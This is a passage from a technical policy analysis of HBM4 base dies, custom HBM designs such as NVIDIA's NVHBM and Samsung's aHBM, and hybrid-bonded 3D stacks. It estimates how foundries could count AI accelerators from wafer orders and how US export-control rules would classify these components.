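The highest total in the table is more than twice the lowest, but a foundry would face much less uncertainty because it knows the exact die area and, if it tests the dies before shipping them, the wafer yield. The remaining unknown is the stacking yield, which only the memory maker knows. If bonds succeed 98% of the time instead of 99%, the share of 12-layer stacks that survive drops from 88.6% to 78.5%, and the same wafers supply about 11% fewer accelerators.

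The number of stacks per accelerator matters more. Shilov reports that TSMC's largest planned interposers have room for up to 12 HBM4 stacks. The 16,000 wafers that supply a million accelerators with eight stacks each would supply only 667,000 with 12. Tom's Hardware wrote in late 2025 that NVIDIA planned to give its Rubin Ultra processor 1 terabyte of HBM4E, which would take 16 stacks of 64 gigabytes. Wccftech's *Next-Gen HBM Architecture Detailed* describes a research roadmap that also puts 16 stacks in one package, for a later generation. At 16 stacks each, the same wafers would supply 500,000 accelerators. Someone who knows the wafer total but not the mix of designs could therefore misjudge the number of accelerators by a factor of two.

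Spare stacks add a smaller error. Memory makers build some stacks for customer qualification, and both they and their customers keep finished stacks in inventory. If a tenth of the stacks in the example were in inventory, the wafers would correspond to 900,000 accelerators instead of a million. Inventory matters less when the count covers several years, but it can distort the count badly while production of a new generation is growing, as it was throughout 2026.

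One advantage of counting base dies rather than memory dies is that every HBM4 stack has exactly one base die. Stacks can have 4, 8, 12 or 16 memory layers, so the number of memory dies is a poor guide to the number of stacks unless the observer also knows the mix of heights. In the example, moving from 12 to 16 layers raises the number of base-die wafers from about 16,000 to 16,600, only because there are more bonds that can fail.

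### What a foundry can learn from a base-die order

TSMC can tell what a base die is for, whereas it cannot be sure what a new customer's compute dies are for, as the Huawei case showed. The base die's customer is a memory company, and the die has a large field of TSVs for the memory above it and a standard interface for the processor beside it. TSMC can safely assume that each working die will become part of an HBM stack, and most of those stacks will end up in AI accelerators. It can tell this before the memory maker has assembled the stack and well before the accelerator exists.

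These orders are also large enough to be easy to notice. The base dies for a million eight-stack accelerators need 12,500 wafers. By the same formula, about 63 dies of the H100's size fit on a wafer, so a million of them need nearly 16,000 wafers before any losses.

Base dies may be most useful as a source of information about accelerators whose compute dies come from another foundry. If Samsung or Intel makes a processor and its designer buys HBM4 from SK hynix, TSMC still makes the base die in each stack. In 2023, TSMC would have had no manufacturing record connected with that accelerator unless it also did the packaging.

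A foundry cannot tell from a standard base die which accelerator it will serve. Micron had six HBM customers in 2025, and TSMC will not be able to tell from a wafer of Micron's standard HBM4E base dies how many will go to each. The same is true within Samsung, whose collaboration with AMD covers HBM4 and AMD's Instinct accelerators. Compute dies are more informative because each belongs to a particular design and the number per package is fixed. Custom base dies, such as those for NVIDIA's NVHBM, would remove much of this limitation.

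TSMC could learn more by comparing its records of base dies, compute dies and packaging, but a gap between them could have an innocent explanation, such as stock, stacking failures or packaging done by other companies.

### Base dies under the January 2025 presumption

BIS wrote its January 2025 presumption with processors in mind, but the wording also fits most foundry-made HBM4 base dies. TSMC's N12FFC+ meets both the node and transistor conditions because it is a 12-nanometre-class process with non-planar, fin-shaped transistors. TSMC's N5 and Samsung's SF4 also meet both. The main counterargument would be that a base die is a component of a memory product and not a "logic" chip. That is hard to reconcile with the industry's own terms, since Samsung calls it a logic base die and Micron calls it a base logic die.

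Micron's in-house HBM4 base die probably falls outside the presumption because Micron makes it on a memory process, and TrendForce describes the transistors in such processes as planar.

Read literally, the rule requires TSMC to presume that SK hynix's base dies are data-centre processors when it ships them to South Korea. The presumption should be easy to rebut. A base die that only passes data along does no multiply-and-add operations, so its total processing performance is zero. South Korea is also one of the partner countries whose companies can qualify as authorised designers. SK hynix could supply a datasheet, and TSMC could ship the dies without an individual licence. If SK hynix relies on authorised status, it must have applied by the end of 2026 to keep using this route. TSMC's quarterly reports to BIS might then include the model and quantity of the base dies. That would give the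 US government a count of one supplier's HBM4, which it never had for HBM3.

The transistor-count exemptions fit much less well, because the attestation has to come from the foundry or an approved OSAT, but SK hynix assembles the stack. Samsung normally avoids this problem because it makes both the base die and the stack in-house. It ships finished HBM, which has its own entry in the control list.

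Base dies made on advanced nodes also raise the transistor count of the accelerator package, because the formula adds up every advanced logic die inside it. If a 12-nanometre-class node fits 35 million transistors on a square millimetre and a 4-nanometre-class node fits 140 million, a base die of 100 square millimetres would count as 3.5 billion transistors from TSMC or 14 billion from Samsung. Without the processor, eight TSMC base dies would total 28 billion, just under the 30-billion limit for packages with HBM, while three Samsung base dies would exceed it at 42 billion.

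Large accelerators exceed the transistor limit even without counting the base dies, so the change matters mainly for smaller chips, such as an FPGA with a few stacks of HBM4. Micron's base dies would probably add nothing to such a chip's count, while Samsung's could push it over the limit. BIS probably did not intend this. A standard base die performs no arithmetic, and its real transistor count must be far below these estimates because most of the die is wiring. Someone would still have to work out that count from the layout file.

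### Could China make HBM4 without advanced logic?

If the best HBM4 needs a foundry's most advanced processes, then limits on Chinese logic production also limit Chinese memory. Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, makes this argument about CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker. SMIC, the most advanced Chinese foundry, lacks extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and struggles to get acceptable yields below 7 nanometres. CXMT would therefore have trouble getting base dies like Samsung's from a domestic supplier.

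Zakaria thinks that export controls would probably not prevent CXMT from ordering base dies from TSMC, but that TSMC might refuse for political reasons. However, the wording of the presumption suggests that the controls would restrict such orders. A Chinese company cannot be an authorised designer, and since November 2026 it cannot use the transistor-count route either. TSMC would therefore need a licence to supply CXMT even at 12 nanometres, unless base dies fall outside the definition of a logic chip.

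The counterargument is that CXMT does not need the best base die. Zakaria himself expects that it could make HBM4 with a 12-nanometre one, which SMIC should be able to make. CXMT could also use a memory process for the base die, as Micron does. He estimates that this would reduce bandwidth by about 10%, because Micron's product then ran at about 9 gigabits per second per line, while SK hynix and Samsung had reached 10 or more. On 2,048 lines, the bandwidth would be 2.3 terabytes per second instead of 2.6, which would still exceed the official standard.

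Events in 2026 have strengthened the reply. SK hynix began mass-producing HBM4 for Vera Rubin with a 12-nanometre base die, and Micron supplied the same platform with a base die made in-house. Zakaria had relayed doubts about Micron's claim of 11 gigabits per second, but whatever the exact speed, NVIDIA accepted the memory for its leading product. An advanced logic node clearly helps with HBM4, but two of the three suppliers have done without one.

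CXMT's larger difficulties are in the rest of the stack. When Zakaria was writing, its DRAM was three generations behind the leaders' and good enough only for memory up to HBM3. He expected that, without EUV, CXMT would reach the DRAM generation that Micron uses in HBM4 but no later one. He also cited forecasts that its HBM3 stack yield would stay below 40% until the second half of 2026, partly because it was adopting a new bonding method. The base die is a more serious obstacle for HBM4E, for which even Micron is moving to TSMC.

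If SMIC made the base dies for CXMT's HBM4, its wafer records would show how many stacks CXMT was planning. If CXMT made the dies with its own memory process, as Micron does, no foundry would have a record of them.

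## Custom base dies take over parts of the accelerator, from late 2024

Since late 2024, chip designers have planned to move circuits from the compute die into the spare room on HBM base dies, starting with the memory controller. In this custom HBM, the base die follows one customer's or platform's design instead of the common standard. An order for custom base dies can point to a particular accelerator, but moving the circuits removes a feature that made the compute die easier to recognise.

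### Moving the memory controller

In an accelerator with standard HBM, the controller on the compute die works out which channel, row and column hold the data the processor needs. It then orders the waiting requests and issues the commands that open each row and read from it. The PHY next to it sends these commands to the base die. Because one company designs the compute die and another makes the stack, both have to follow JEDEC's standard exactly. Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026) describes the drawback of this compatibility as a very wide, very slow interface.

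With the controller in the base die, the compute die only has to request data by address. The memory commands stay inside the stack, so the two dies no longer need a standard memory interface between them. Designers can instead use a private link with fewer, faster lines. For example, 512 lines at 32 gigabits per second carry as much data as HBM4's 2,048 lines at 8 gigabits per second.

The compute die no longer has to hold the controllers, and the narrower link takes up less of its edge. Edge space is scarce because the wires to each stack have to be short.

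The main drawback is heat. According to ServeTheHome's report on Samsung's Hot Chips talk, the PHY is the largest block on a standard base die, and Samsung plans to replace it with a smaller die-to-die link. Samsung expects the power density to rise from 0.5 to over 2 watts per square millimetre as speeds roughly double between HBM4E and HBM5. It proposes a "heat path block" that would lower the peak temperature by more than 35% if it covered over half of the PHY. Samsung considers the extra heat from the controller manageable.

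Samsung could also use the spare area on the base die for extra memory that stores the addresses of failed cells and redirects requests to working ones. Sensors could track temperature, voltage and ageing, and controllers on the die's outer edge could connect more memory outside the stack. The memory dies above would be the same as in standard HBM, so an inspector would have to examine the base die to tell a custom stack from a standard one.

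### From Marvell's design to NVIDIA's

Marvell (2024), an American company that designs custom chips for cloud providers, announced an early version of this arrangement in December 2024. Its design uses a faster serial link to the base die and moves "HBM support logic" there. Marvell said this would cut the interface's power use by up to 70% and save up to 25% of the silicon area, and that designers could use the savings to add computing circuits or up to 33% more memory stacks. An accelerator with six stacks could then have eight. Micron, Samsung and SK hynix agreed to help define and develop the memory.

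ServeTheHome's *Marvell Custom HBM Compute Architecture for Custom Hyper-Scale XPUs* (2024) noted that such memory would no longer be an off-the-shelf product, and that the freed area could also hold compression and security circuits. Marvell still offers the design, and its product page, *Custom HBM Compute Architecture*, lists the same savings and cites an estimate that a quarter of AI processors will use custom designs by 2028. That estimate covers all custom processors, many of which may keep standard HBM.

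TSMC presented its own custom base die in November 2025. TrendForce's *TSMC Unveils Custom C-HBM4E Details* (2025), citing the German outlet HardwareLUXX, reports that TSMC will make the custom HBM4E base die on N3P, a 3-nanometre process, with the memory controller and a custom PHY on the die. It will run at 0.75 volts, compared with 0.8 volts for TSMC's 12-nanometre HBM4 base dies. TSMC puts its efficiency at twice that of base dies made on a DRAM process, compared with 1.5 times for the 12-nanometre version. By those figures, the N3P die would use 25% less energy than the 12-nanometre one for the same work. The lower voltage accounts for a saving of only about 12%, so the rest has to come from smaller circuits and the new design.

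On 26 August 2026, NVIDIA announced NVHBM as part of NVLink Fusion, a programme that lets other companies connect their own accelerators to NVIDIA's server racks and networking. NVHBM puts NVIDIA's memory controller in the base die, and NVIDIA says it will use the same technology in its own future processors. *NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) describes it as an extension of existing custom HBM and an attempt by NVIDIA to set the terms on which other companies' chips connect to memory. Counterpoint Research agrees that the architecture is old, and notes that Marvell specified it earlier and in more detail.

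### NVIDIA's figures

According to NVIDIA's technical post, NVHBM provides up to 30% more bandwidth per stack than standard HBM4E, uses up to 15% less memory power, and needs up to 67% less area for the PHY and its supporting circuits. The figure for the silicon this frees on the compute die is up to 25% in the post's table and in NVIDIA's announcement, but up to 30% in the post's text.

A simple calculation shows how much of the compute die the memory interface would have to occupy for these figures to fit together. Let *p* be the interface's share of the die with standard HBM4E. Shrinking the interface by 67% frees 0.67*p*, which adds to the 1 − *p* that was already available for other circuits. For a gain of 25%:

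*0.67p ÷ (1 − p) = 0.25, so p = about 27%*

For a gain of 30%, the interface would have to take up about 31% of the die. Either way, its share would have to be more than a quarter, which suggests an accelerator with many stacks. Designs with fewer stacks would gain less. The post also describes the compute die expanding into space freed elsewhere in the package, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

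NVIDIA's 15% saving in memory power can be checked in a similar way. NVIDIA says the savings would make room for up to 15,000 more accelerators in a one-gigawatt data centre whose accelerators use 2,000 watts each. Ignoring cooling and other equipment, such a data centre holds 500,000 accelerators, so each would have to use about 58 watts less. If that is 15% of the memory's power, the memory uses about 390 watts, or roughly a fifth of the accelerator's total, which is plausible for a large accelerator. Marvell's 70% saving is compatible with NVIDIA's 15% because Marvell counts only the interface, while NVIDIA counts all of the memory.

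The figures may be wrong even though they agree. Counterpoint Research objects that outsiders can check the basis for only the 67% reduction in area, which follows from the number of pins. The other claims depend on a comparison with HBM4E, which was not yet shipping, and NVIDIA had not disclosed the exact baseline.

If NVIDIA is comparing NVHBM with an official minimum, its advantage over actual HBM4E products could be small. Samsung's HBM4, for example, runs 46% faster than the official HBM4 speed, so a product 30% faster than the standard would be slower than Samsung's. The area figure is the most relevant for recognising accelerators and the best supported.

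### Who designs, makes and assembles the base die

With custom HBM, the company that sells the stack no longer designs the base die alone. According to a TrendForce analyst in *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (郑, 2026), memory makers design standard base dies themselves, but will design custom ones with chip designers and can have TSMC make them. NVIDIA goes further with NVHBM by supplying a single design for the controller, interface and link protocol.

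| Arrangement | Designer of the base die | Maker of the base die | Assembler of the stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard HBM4 | Memory maker | TSMC for SK hynix; Samsung and Micron make their own | Memory maker |
| Marvell's custom HBM | Marvell with its customer and the memory maker | Not announced | Memory maker |
| Micron's custom HBM4E | Micron with its customer | TSMC (confirmed) | Micron |
| NVHBM | NVIDIA | TSMC (reported) | SK hynix, Samsung and Micron (reported) |

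Micron, which uses TSMC for HBM4E, is the only memory maker to have confirmed a foundry arrangement for custom base dies. Hsiao contrasts this with the Samsung and SK hynix arrangements, which had been reported but not confirmed as of September 2026.

The report about Samsung comes from the Seoul Economic Daily, which cited unnamed industry sources in October 2026. According to Reuters' *Samsung to use TSMC technology for Nvidia’s next-generation memory chips* (2026), the newspaper wrote that NVIDIA had asked all three memory makers to use TSMC for NVHBM base dies and a particular generation of DRAM for the dies stacked on top. Samsung reportedly agreed to use TSMC's 3-nanometre process but will keep making base dies in-house for standard HBM and other customers' custom products. It is also considering using its own foundry to make NVHBM base dies if TSMC runs short of capacity.

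張 (2026), in *破天荒！韓媒：三星應輝達要求 下一代HBM基礎晶粒採用台積電3奈米製程*, relays the newspaper's explanation that memory makers produce base dies in different ways, so NVIDIA could not be sure that stacks with the same design would perform alike and would have to validate each supplier's version separately. This fits NVIDIA's stated aim of one standard implementation from several suppliers. But Reuters and 張 both rely on the same newspaper, so they do not confirm the story independently. Samsung told 郑 that it does not comment on matters involving customers.

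SK hynix's plans are less settled. TrendForce cites a Korean report that the company will use TSMC's 12-nanometre process for mainstream base dies and 3 nanometres for premium ones, including those for NVIDIA's top processors and Google's TPUs. According to other Korean reports, SK hynix is considering Intel. In *Intel statt TSMC?*, Rißka doubts that SK hynix would leave TSMC, because Intel lacks the capacity for such large orders and cannot fully supply itself. He thinks Intel is more likely to become an additional supplier, perhaps for a packaging plant that SK hynix is building in the United States and plans to open in late 2029. He also mentions reports that SK hynix ran into problems in spring 2026 and that TSMC's 3-nanometre base die was not ready.

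If NVIDIA does insist on TSMC, Intel could compete only for SK hynix's standard base dies and for other companies' custom ones.

NVIDIA named Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design company, as the first customer to work on NVHBM, but it is not confirmed which chip will use the technology. Counterpoint Research writes that the collaboration will begin with Trainium4, Amazon's next accelerator. But NVIDIA's announcement connects Trainium4 only with NVLink Fusion, and Annapurna's statement refers to unspecified "future AWS infrastructure designs". *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* (Amir, 2026) also notes that the customer has not said which chip will use NVHBM.

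### Tying base-die wafers to an accelerator

If a base die is designed for a single accelerator programme, TSMC can tell which accelerator it is for, because the design has its own masks (the patterned plates used to print circuits) and works only with a compute die that has the matching link. Anyone who knows the programme can usually also find out how many stacks each package needs.

Suppose that TSMC makes 10,000 wafers of base dies, each 130 square millimetres, and that yields match the earlier HBM4 example. The wafers would supply:

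*10,000 × 485 × 0.90 × 0.886 × 0.98 = about 3.8 million stacks*

If these base dies were standard, they could supply 474,000 accelerators with eight stacks each or 237,000 with 16. If they were made for a single eight-stack design, the total would be 474,000, apart from errors in the yield estimates and any stock.

Stock is also easier to interpret, because a memory maker can sell spare standard stacks to another customer but must hold spare custom stacks for the accelerator they fit. Someone who removed a custom stack from its package would struggle to reuse it, because they would need a compute die with the same private link and the details of how the link works.

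Custom base dies are likely to appear first in the programmes that are already easiest to identify. ServeTheHome said of Marvell's design that such customisation "does not happen for small orders". Large cloud companies and NVIDIA can afford it, and TSMC already knows who they are. A company that wanted to hide its accelerators would have good reason to buy standard HBM.

NVHBM also identifies a platform rather than a single accelerator. The same base die could be used in NVIDIA's own processors, Annapurna's chips and chips from customers of MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. Counterpoint Research reports that MediaTek adopted NVLink Fusion five days after the NVHBM announcement, in a deal that included $3.5 billion from NVIDIA, and will offer it to customers that commission accelerators. TSMC might see a large order for NVHBM base dies without knowing how many were for each of these chips.

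On the other hand, if the October report is correct, TSMC would see orders from all three memory makers, not only SK hynix. It could then count almost every NVHBM base die, unless Samsung's foundry took over some of the work. The memory makers would still know who bought the finished stacks.

NVIDIA would know which of its competitors are building accelerators around NVHBM, because it designs the base die, validates it with the memory makers and decides who may use it. It might also learn how many they build, depending on contract terms that it has not published.

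### Recognising a compute die without its memory interface

A standard HBM interface is fairly easy to find in a chip's layout. Each stack needs its own PHY at the edge of the compute die. The PHY has repeated blocks for its channels and a standard pattern of contacts. An engineer with the layout file or a photograph of the bare die can count the PHYs and estimate how many stacks the chip supports.

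A private link is smaller, and it is less distinctive because designers use similar links to join two compute dies or to connect a processor to a networking die. In NVLink Fusion, for example, a separate small die connects the accelerator to NVIDIA's network. An engineer who found several die-to-die links on a compute die might not be able to tell which ones led to memory.

This matters most when a foundry makes dies for an unfamiliar customer and another company packages them. TSMC faced a similar problem when its dies ended up in Huawei's accelerators. A foundry that examined the layout and found a standard HBM interface could at least have asked why the chip needed HBM.

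A designer could exploit the change by having one foundry make a compute die with only general-purpose links and another make the matching base die. But the designer would also need a memory maker to build stacks on that base die, and the three main ones would probably not take on a custom project without knowing the customer. A Chinese designer might turn to CXMT, but it has the production problems described earlier.

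Much of the compute die would still look like part of an accelerator. It would probably be very large and contain thousands of repeated arithmetic units, and designers would use some of the freed space to add more of them. BIS's January 2025 presumption also does not depend on finding an HBM interface.

The finished package changes even less. The HBM stacks still sit beside the compute die, where an X-ray can show them. NVIDIA describes simpler interposer wiring but keeps the interposer.

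### Processing inside the base die

Samsung wants to put processing elements (small arithmetic circuits) in the base die as well as the memory controller. It calls this design advanced HBM, or aHBM. The base die would do part of the accelerator's work next to the memory and send only the results to the compute die, which would reduce traffic across the interposer and save power.

When an AI model multiplies a large table of stored numbers by a short list of inputs, the whole table normally has to cross the interposer. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up about 33.6 megabytes. If the base die did the multiplication, only 4,096 inputs and 4,096 results would cross, or about 16 kilobytes in total.

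The saving shrinks when the compute die can use the table for many inputs at once, because it then needs to fetch the table only once. Samsung lists limited silicon area and rising heat as the main obstacles. It presents aHBM as the second phase of a roadmap whose third phase bonds the memory on top of the processor.

With aHBM, the base dies would do part of an accelerator's arithmetic. If different foundries made the base dies and the compute die, someone counting accelerators would not find a complete record of the chip's performance at either foundry.

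### How the HBM control would apply

A custom stack with only a memory controller in its base die is clearly still HBM under entry 3A090.c, because that die fits the entry's description of a control interface even better than a standard base die does. The private link does not change this, since memory does not have to follow JEDEC's standard to count as HBM.

aHBM is harder to classify. Its base die is both a control interface and a processor, so an exporter could argue that the stack's "dominant function" is processing and that it no longer counts as HBM. The processor limits in 3A090.a and 3A090.b would then apply, and the notes to those limits list "in-memory processors" among the chips they cover.

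But an aHBM stack would probably fall far below those limits. Suppose that its processing elements use each number once as it arrives from memory. At HBM4's official bandwidth of 2,048 gigabytes per second, they would receive about 1.02 trillion 16-bit numbers per second and perform one multiply-and-add operation on each. The total processing performance would be:

*2 × 1.02 × 16 = about 33*

The lowest threshold in 3A090.a and 3A090.b is 1,600, nearly 50 times higher. A stack that counted as a processor could therefore fall outside both the processor limits and the HBM control. It would reach 1,600 only if its circuits could use each number about 50 times, which would take much more area and produce much more heat.

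This result is a good argument against calling processing the dominant function, because such a stack would do very little arithmetic for a chip of its size and customers would buy it mainly for its memory. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register (2024) also supports this reading. BIS excluded memory inside larger products because it considered the controls on those products sufficient, and its concern was HBM sold on its own to companies building AI chips. An aHBM stack sold separately would raise the same concern. BIS would probably classify the stack as HBM, but the text leaves enough doubt that an exporter should ask BIS.

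The entry covers memory with more than 2 gigabytes per second of bandwidth per square millimetre, but it does not specify whether to measure that bandwidth inside the stack or at its outer link. The two are normally similar, but the outer link could be much slower in an aHBM stack that did most of its work internally. If bandwidth were measured at the outer link, a stack with a footprint of 130 square millimetres would not exceed the limit at 260 gigabytes per second or less, even if the memory inside were as fast as HBM4.

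The same ambiguity affects Licence Exception HBM, which allows some memory to go to China without an individual licence. BIS limits the exception to memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and requires the designer of the combined chip to buy the memory directly. A standard HBM4 stack of 130 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of nearly 16, so it cannot qualify. An aHBM stack of the same area might qualify if BIS measured only its outer link and that link ran at no more than about 429 gigabytes per second.

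Custom base dies also affect the whole accelerator's classification, because they add even more to its estimated transistor count than Samsung's 4-nanometre base dies do. At an assumed 200 million transistors per square millimetre, two 3-nanometre base dies of 130 square millimetres each would exceed the 30-billion limit on their own.

Performance density, the TPP per square millimetre of advanced logic, moves in the other direction, because that area appears to include base dies with non-planar transistors. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a 500-square-millimetre compute die has a performance density of 8, well above the 5.92 that puts it in 3A090.a. Adding four such base dies of 130 square millimetres each lowers the density to 3.9 and moves the chip to the less restricted 3A090.b. With the same base dies added, a chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a 400-square-millimetre compute die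 would drop from 5.75 to 2.5 and fall outside both categories.

Standard base dies on TSMC's 12-nanometre process would have the same effect. This would not change how the largest accelerators are classified, because any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800 falls under 3A090.a regardless of its performance density.

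## Hybrid-bonded 3D stacks, from 2023 to the designs planned for 2028

3D stacking puts active dies on top of one another, whereas custom HBM moves circuits from one die to another but leaves the memory beside the processor. Fast processors are usually stacked by hybrid bonding, which joins two pieces of silicon directly, copper to copper and insulator to insulator, without solder. AMD introduced accelerators built this way in 2023, and NVIDIA plans to stack dies in its Feynman generation in 2028.

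### How hybrid bonding works

The factory covers each wafer with a layer of insulator, usually based on silicon oxide, etches small cavities into it and fills them with copper. It then polishes off the surplus metal, which leaves flat copper pads set in the insulator. *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface* describes the steps that follow. A plasma makes the insulator reactive, and the factory has to clean both surfaces thoroughly and line up the pads before the surfaces touch. The surfaces stick together on contact at room temperature, and an oven then heats them until the copper joins too.

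Polishing has to leave the copper slightly lower than the insulator, because pads that stuck out would hold the surfaces apart. The heat closes the remaining gap. According to *Low-Temperature Cu/SiO2 Hybrid Bonding with Low Contact Resistance Using (111)-Oriented Cu Surfaces*, copper expands by 16.6 millionths of its length per degree, and the oxide by only 4.4. If the pads are 1 micrometre deep and the oven is 280 degrees hotter than the room, two facing pads can close a gap of roughly:

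*2 × 1,000 nanometres × (16.6 − 4.4) × 10⁻⁶ × 280 = about 7 nanometres*

The real figure depends on the shape of the pads, but the polishing clearly has to be accurate to a few nanometres.

Dust is just as serious a problem. A particle 1 micrometre thick can leave a gap hundreds of micrometres wide, according to *YAP+*, a model of how often these bonds fail (Chen and Gupta, 2025). With pads 2 micrometres apart, a gap 200 micrometres across would break about 7,900 connections.

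Manufacturers accept these difficulties because solder needs much more room. Engineers compare joints by their pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring connections. Small solder bumps with a pitch of 30 micrometres give about 1,100 connections per square millimetre. A pitch of 10 micrometres gives 10,000, and 1 micrometre gives a million. In *Technical Challenges for Ultra Fine Pitch Hybrid Bonding*, Woychik, Abdilla and colleagues (2026) say hybrid bonding becomes necessary at a pitch of about 10 micrometres. Several of them work for NHanced, which sells bonding services, or Besi, which sells bonding machines, so they have a commercial interest in this claim.

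A factory can bond two whole wafers or place single dies on a wafer. Whole wafers are faster to bond and easier to align, but each die is bonded to whichever die lies opposite it, even a faulty one. If 80% of the dies on each wafer work and the faults are random, only 64% of the pairs will have two working dies. The dies on both wafers also need matching layouts, which suits memory better than processors.

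Placing single dies is slower, but the factory can test them first and combine dies of different sizes and process nodes. The machine has to place each die accurately. Chen and Gupta recommend a total error of no more than half the diameter of the lower pad, or 500 nanometres for a 1-micrometre pad. The Besi machine that Woychik and colleagues tested has a specified error of less than 200 nanometres.

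Hybrid bonding also changes who can bond the chips. OSATs have long attached chips with solder. Woychik and colleagues say that below a pitch of 10 micrometres, the bonding company needs equipment like that used for a chip's upper wiring layers, and has to plan the design with the wafer factory from the start. This favours foundries, although specialists such as NHanced also offer the service. TSMC calls its version SoIC (system on integrated chips).

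### AMD's MI300 family

AMD's MI300X was one of the early accelerators to use hybrid bonding in volume. AMD describes it as one logical processor made of a dozen small dies, which it calls chiplets. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD unveils Instinct MI300X GPU and MI300A APU*, eight 5-nanometre compute dies sit on four 6-nanometre dies that handle memory and communication. Eight HBM3 stacks provide 192 gigabytes of memory.

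TSMC makes the compute dies and bonds them. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* identifies the bonding as SoIC and the layer underneath as a CoWoS interposer. TSMC therefore sees the compute dies at three stages: as wafers, when it bonds them, and when it mounts the bonded dies beside the HBM. For the MI300X, stacking gives TSMC one more record than it had for the H100.

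An outsider can't tell from the height of the MI300X package that it contains stacked processor dies. The package is 4.9 millimetres thick, thinner than the H100's 5.48 millimetres.

The number of compute dies per accelerator also varies. The MI300X uses eight, while the MI300A, a related product that includes CPU cores, uses six, so 8 million working compute dies would supply 1 million MI300Xs or 1.33 million MI300As. AMD's next generation, the MI350, keeps eight compute dies but moves them to a 3-nanometre process. Wccftech reports that they sit on two larger 6-nanometre bottom dies, four on each. Anyone estimating accelerator numbers from bottom dies therefore has to divide by four for the MI300X and by two for the MI350.

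### Broadcom's custom accelerators and NVIDIA's Feynman

Broadcom, an American company that designs accelerators for large cloud and AI companies, announced its stacked platform, 3.5D XDSiP, in December 2024. The platform bonds dies face to face, with their wiring layers toward each other, and places the bonded dies beside HBM in a 2.5D package. Broadcom's lead design had four compute dies, one communication die and six HBM stacks, and used TSMC's leading process nodes and CoWoS. The platform allows more than 6,000 square millimetres of silicon in one package, over seven times the area of the H100's compute die.

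TSMC can recognise such a product easily, but its direct customer may be Broadcom rather than the company that will use the accelerator.

NVIDIA kept its compute dies side by side through the Rubin generation. At its March 2026 conference, it confirmed that Feynman would arrive in 2028 with stacked dies and custom HBM, according to *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* (Mujtaba, 2026). NVIDIA did not say which dies would go on top, so the design could place compute dies on a communication die, as in the MI300X, or processors on a layer of fast memory.

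Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia – The Inference Kingdom Expands*, interpret the announcement to mean SoIC hybrid bonding combined with TSMC's A16 process, a successor to the company's 2-nanometre technology. A supply-chain report, 凤凰网's *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), gives the same bonding method and process, and forecasts Feynman for the second half of 2028. The process node of the other dies in the stack is not public.

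It is less clear who will do the final packaging. Mujtaba thought in March that NVIDIA would use Intel's packaging, which joins dies with small silicon bridges instead of a full interposer. In July, *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) reported that Intel was close to a contract to supply packaging and wafers for Feynman. If TSMC bonded the dies and Intel then joined them to the HBM, TSMC would know how many stacks it had shipped, but only Intel would know how many became finished accelerators. If Intel also made some of the dies, neither foundry would have the full wafer records.

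### Hybrid bonding inside the HBM stack

Memory makers have been slower to adopt hybrid bonding. In September 2025, TrendForce's *Breaking the Memory Wall* (2025) reported that they were considering it for 16-layer HBM4 and had confirmed plans to use it in 20-layer HBM5. SK hynix said at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 that it did not expect to use hybrid bonding before HBM5. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) attributes the delay partly to a change in the memory standard.

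An HBM4 stack can be at most 775 micrometres tall, the thickness of a standard logic wafer. A taller stack would stick out above the processor and get in the way of the cooling plate. The limit was 720 micrometres up to HBM3E, and raising it gave solder more room. Suppose that each memory die is 33 micrometres thick and each soldered gap is 10 micrometres. The layers then take up:

*16 × (33 + 10) = 688 micrometres*

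This leaves 87 micrometres for the base die and everything else. Twenty soldered layers would need 860 micrometres and would not fit. Hybrid bonding removes the gaps between layers, so 20 layers would need 660 micrometres, which explains why the industry linked it to stacks of that height. But according to Tom's Hardware, companies are now discussing a limit of 825 to 900 micrometres for 20-layer stacks. A higher limit would let them keep using solder.

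HBM5 may not adopt hybrid bonding either. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, cites industry sources who think the short-term case for hybrid bonding has weakened. Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, reports that cost and process control could delay it past HBM5.

Hybrid bonding would mainly make finished stacks harder to inspect, because no rows of solder bumps would show where one memory die ended and the next began. The change of bonding method would not by itself alter who makes the base dies or their number, which would stay at one per stack. The memory maker could still assemble the stack.

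### Memory on top of the processor

Bonding memory to the compute die would change the supply chain more. The memory maker might send wafers or single dies to the company doing the bonding, instead of finished stacks that a packaging plant could count.

Samsung proposes zHBM, the third phase of the roadmap that includes aHBM. According to Wang (2026), in *Samsung bets on zHBM as 2.5D memory nears its limits*, the company wants to raise an AI system's output from about 100 to 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second for each user. This target is for a whole system, so it gives little indication of how much of the gain would come from stacking the memory.

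NVIDIA may start with a more specialised chip. In a $20 billion deal, it licensed the technology of Groq, which designs accelerators that answer users' requests very quickly, and hired most of Groq's staff. Patel and colleagues report that Groq's LP40, planned alongside Feynman, is to have DRAM bonded directly to it. TSMC would make the processor on a 3-nanometre process and SK hynix would supply the DRAM. The bonded memory would be slightly slower than the memory built into the processor but could hold much more.

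SK hynix is preparing for more work of this kind. Kwon reports that its American subsidiary began recruiting engineers in August 2026 to work with US customers on designing logic dies for stacked DRAM. The company has not named a foundry. It also wants to make memory cells and their control circuits on separate processes and join them, so a logic foundry would make part of the DRAM itself.

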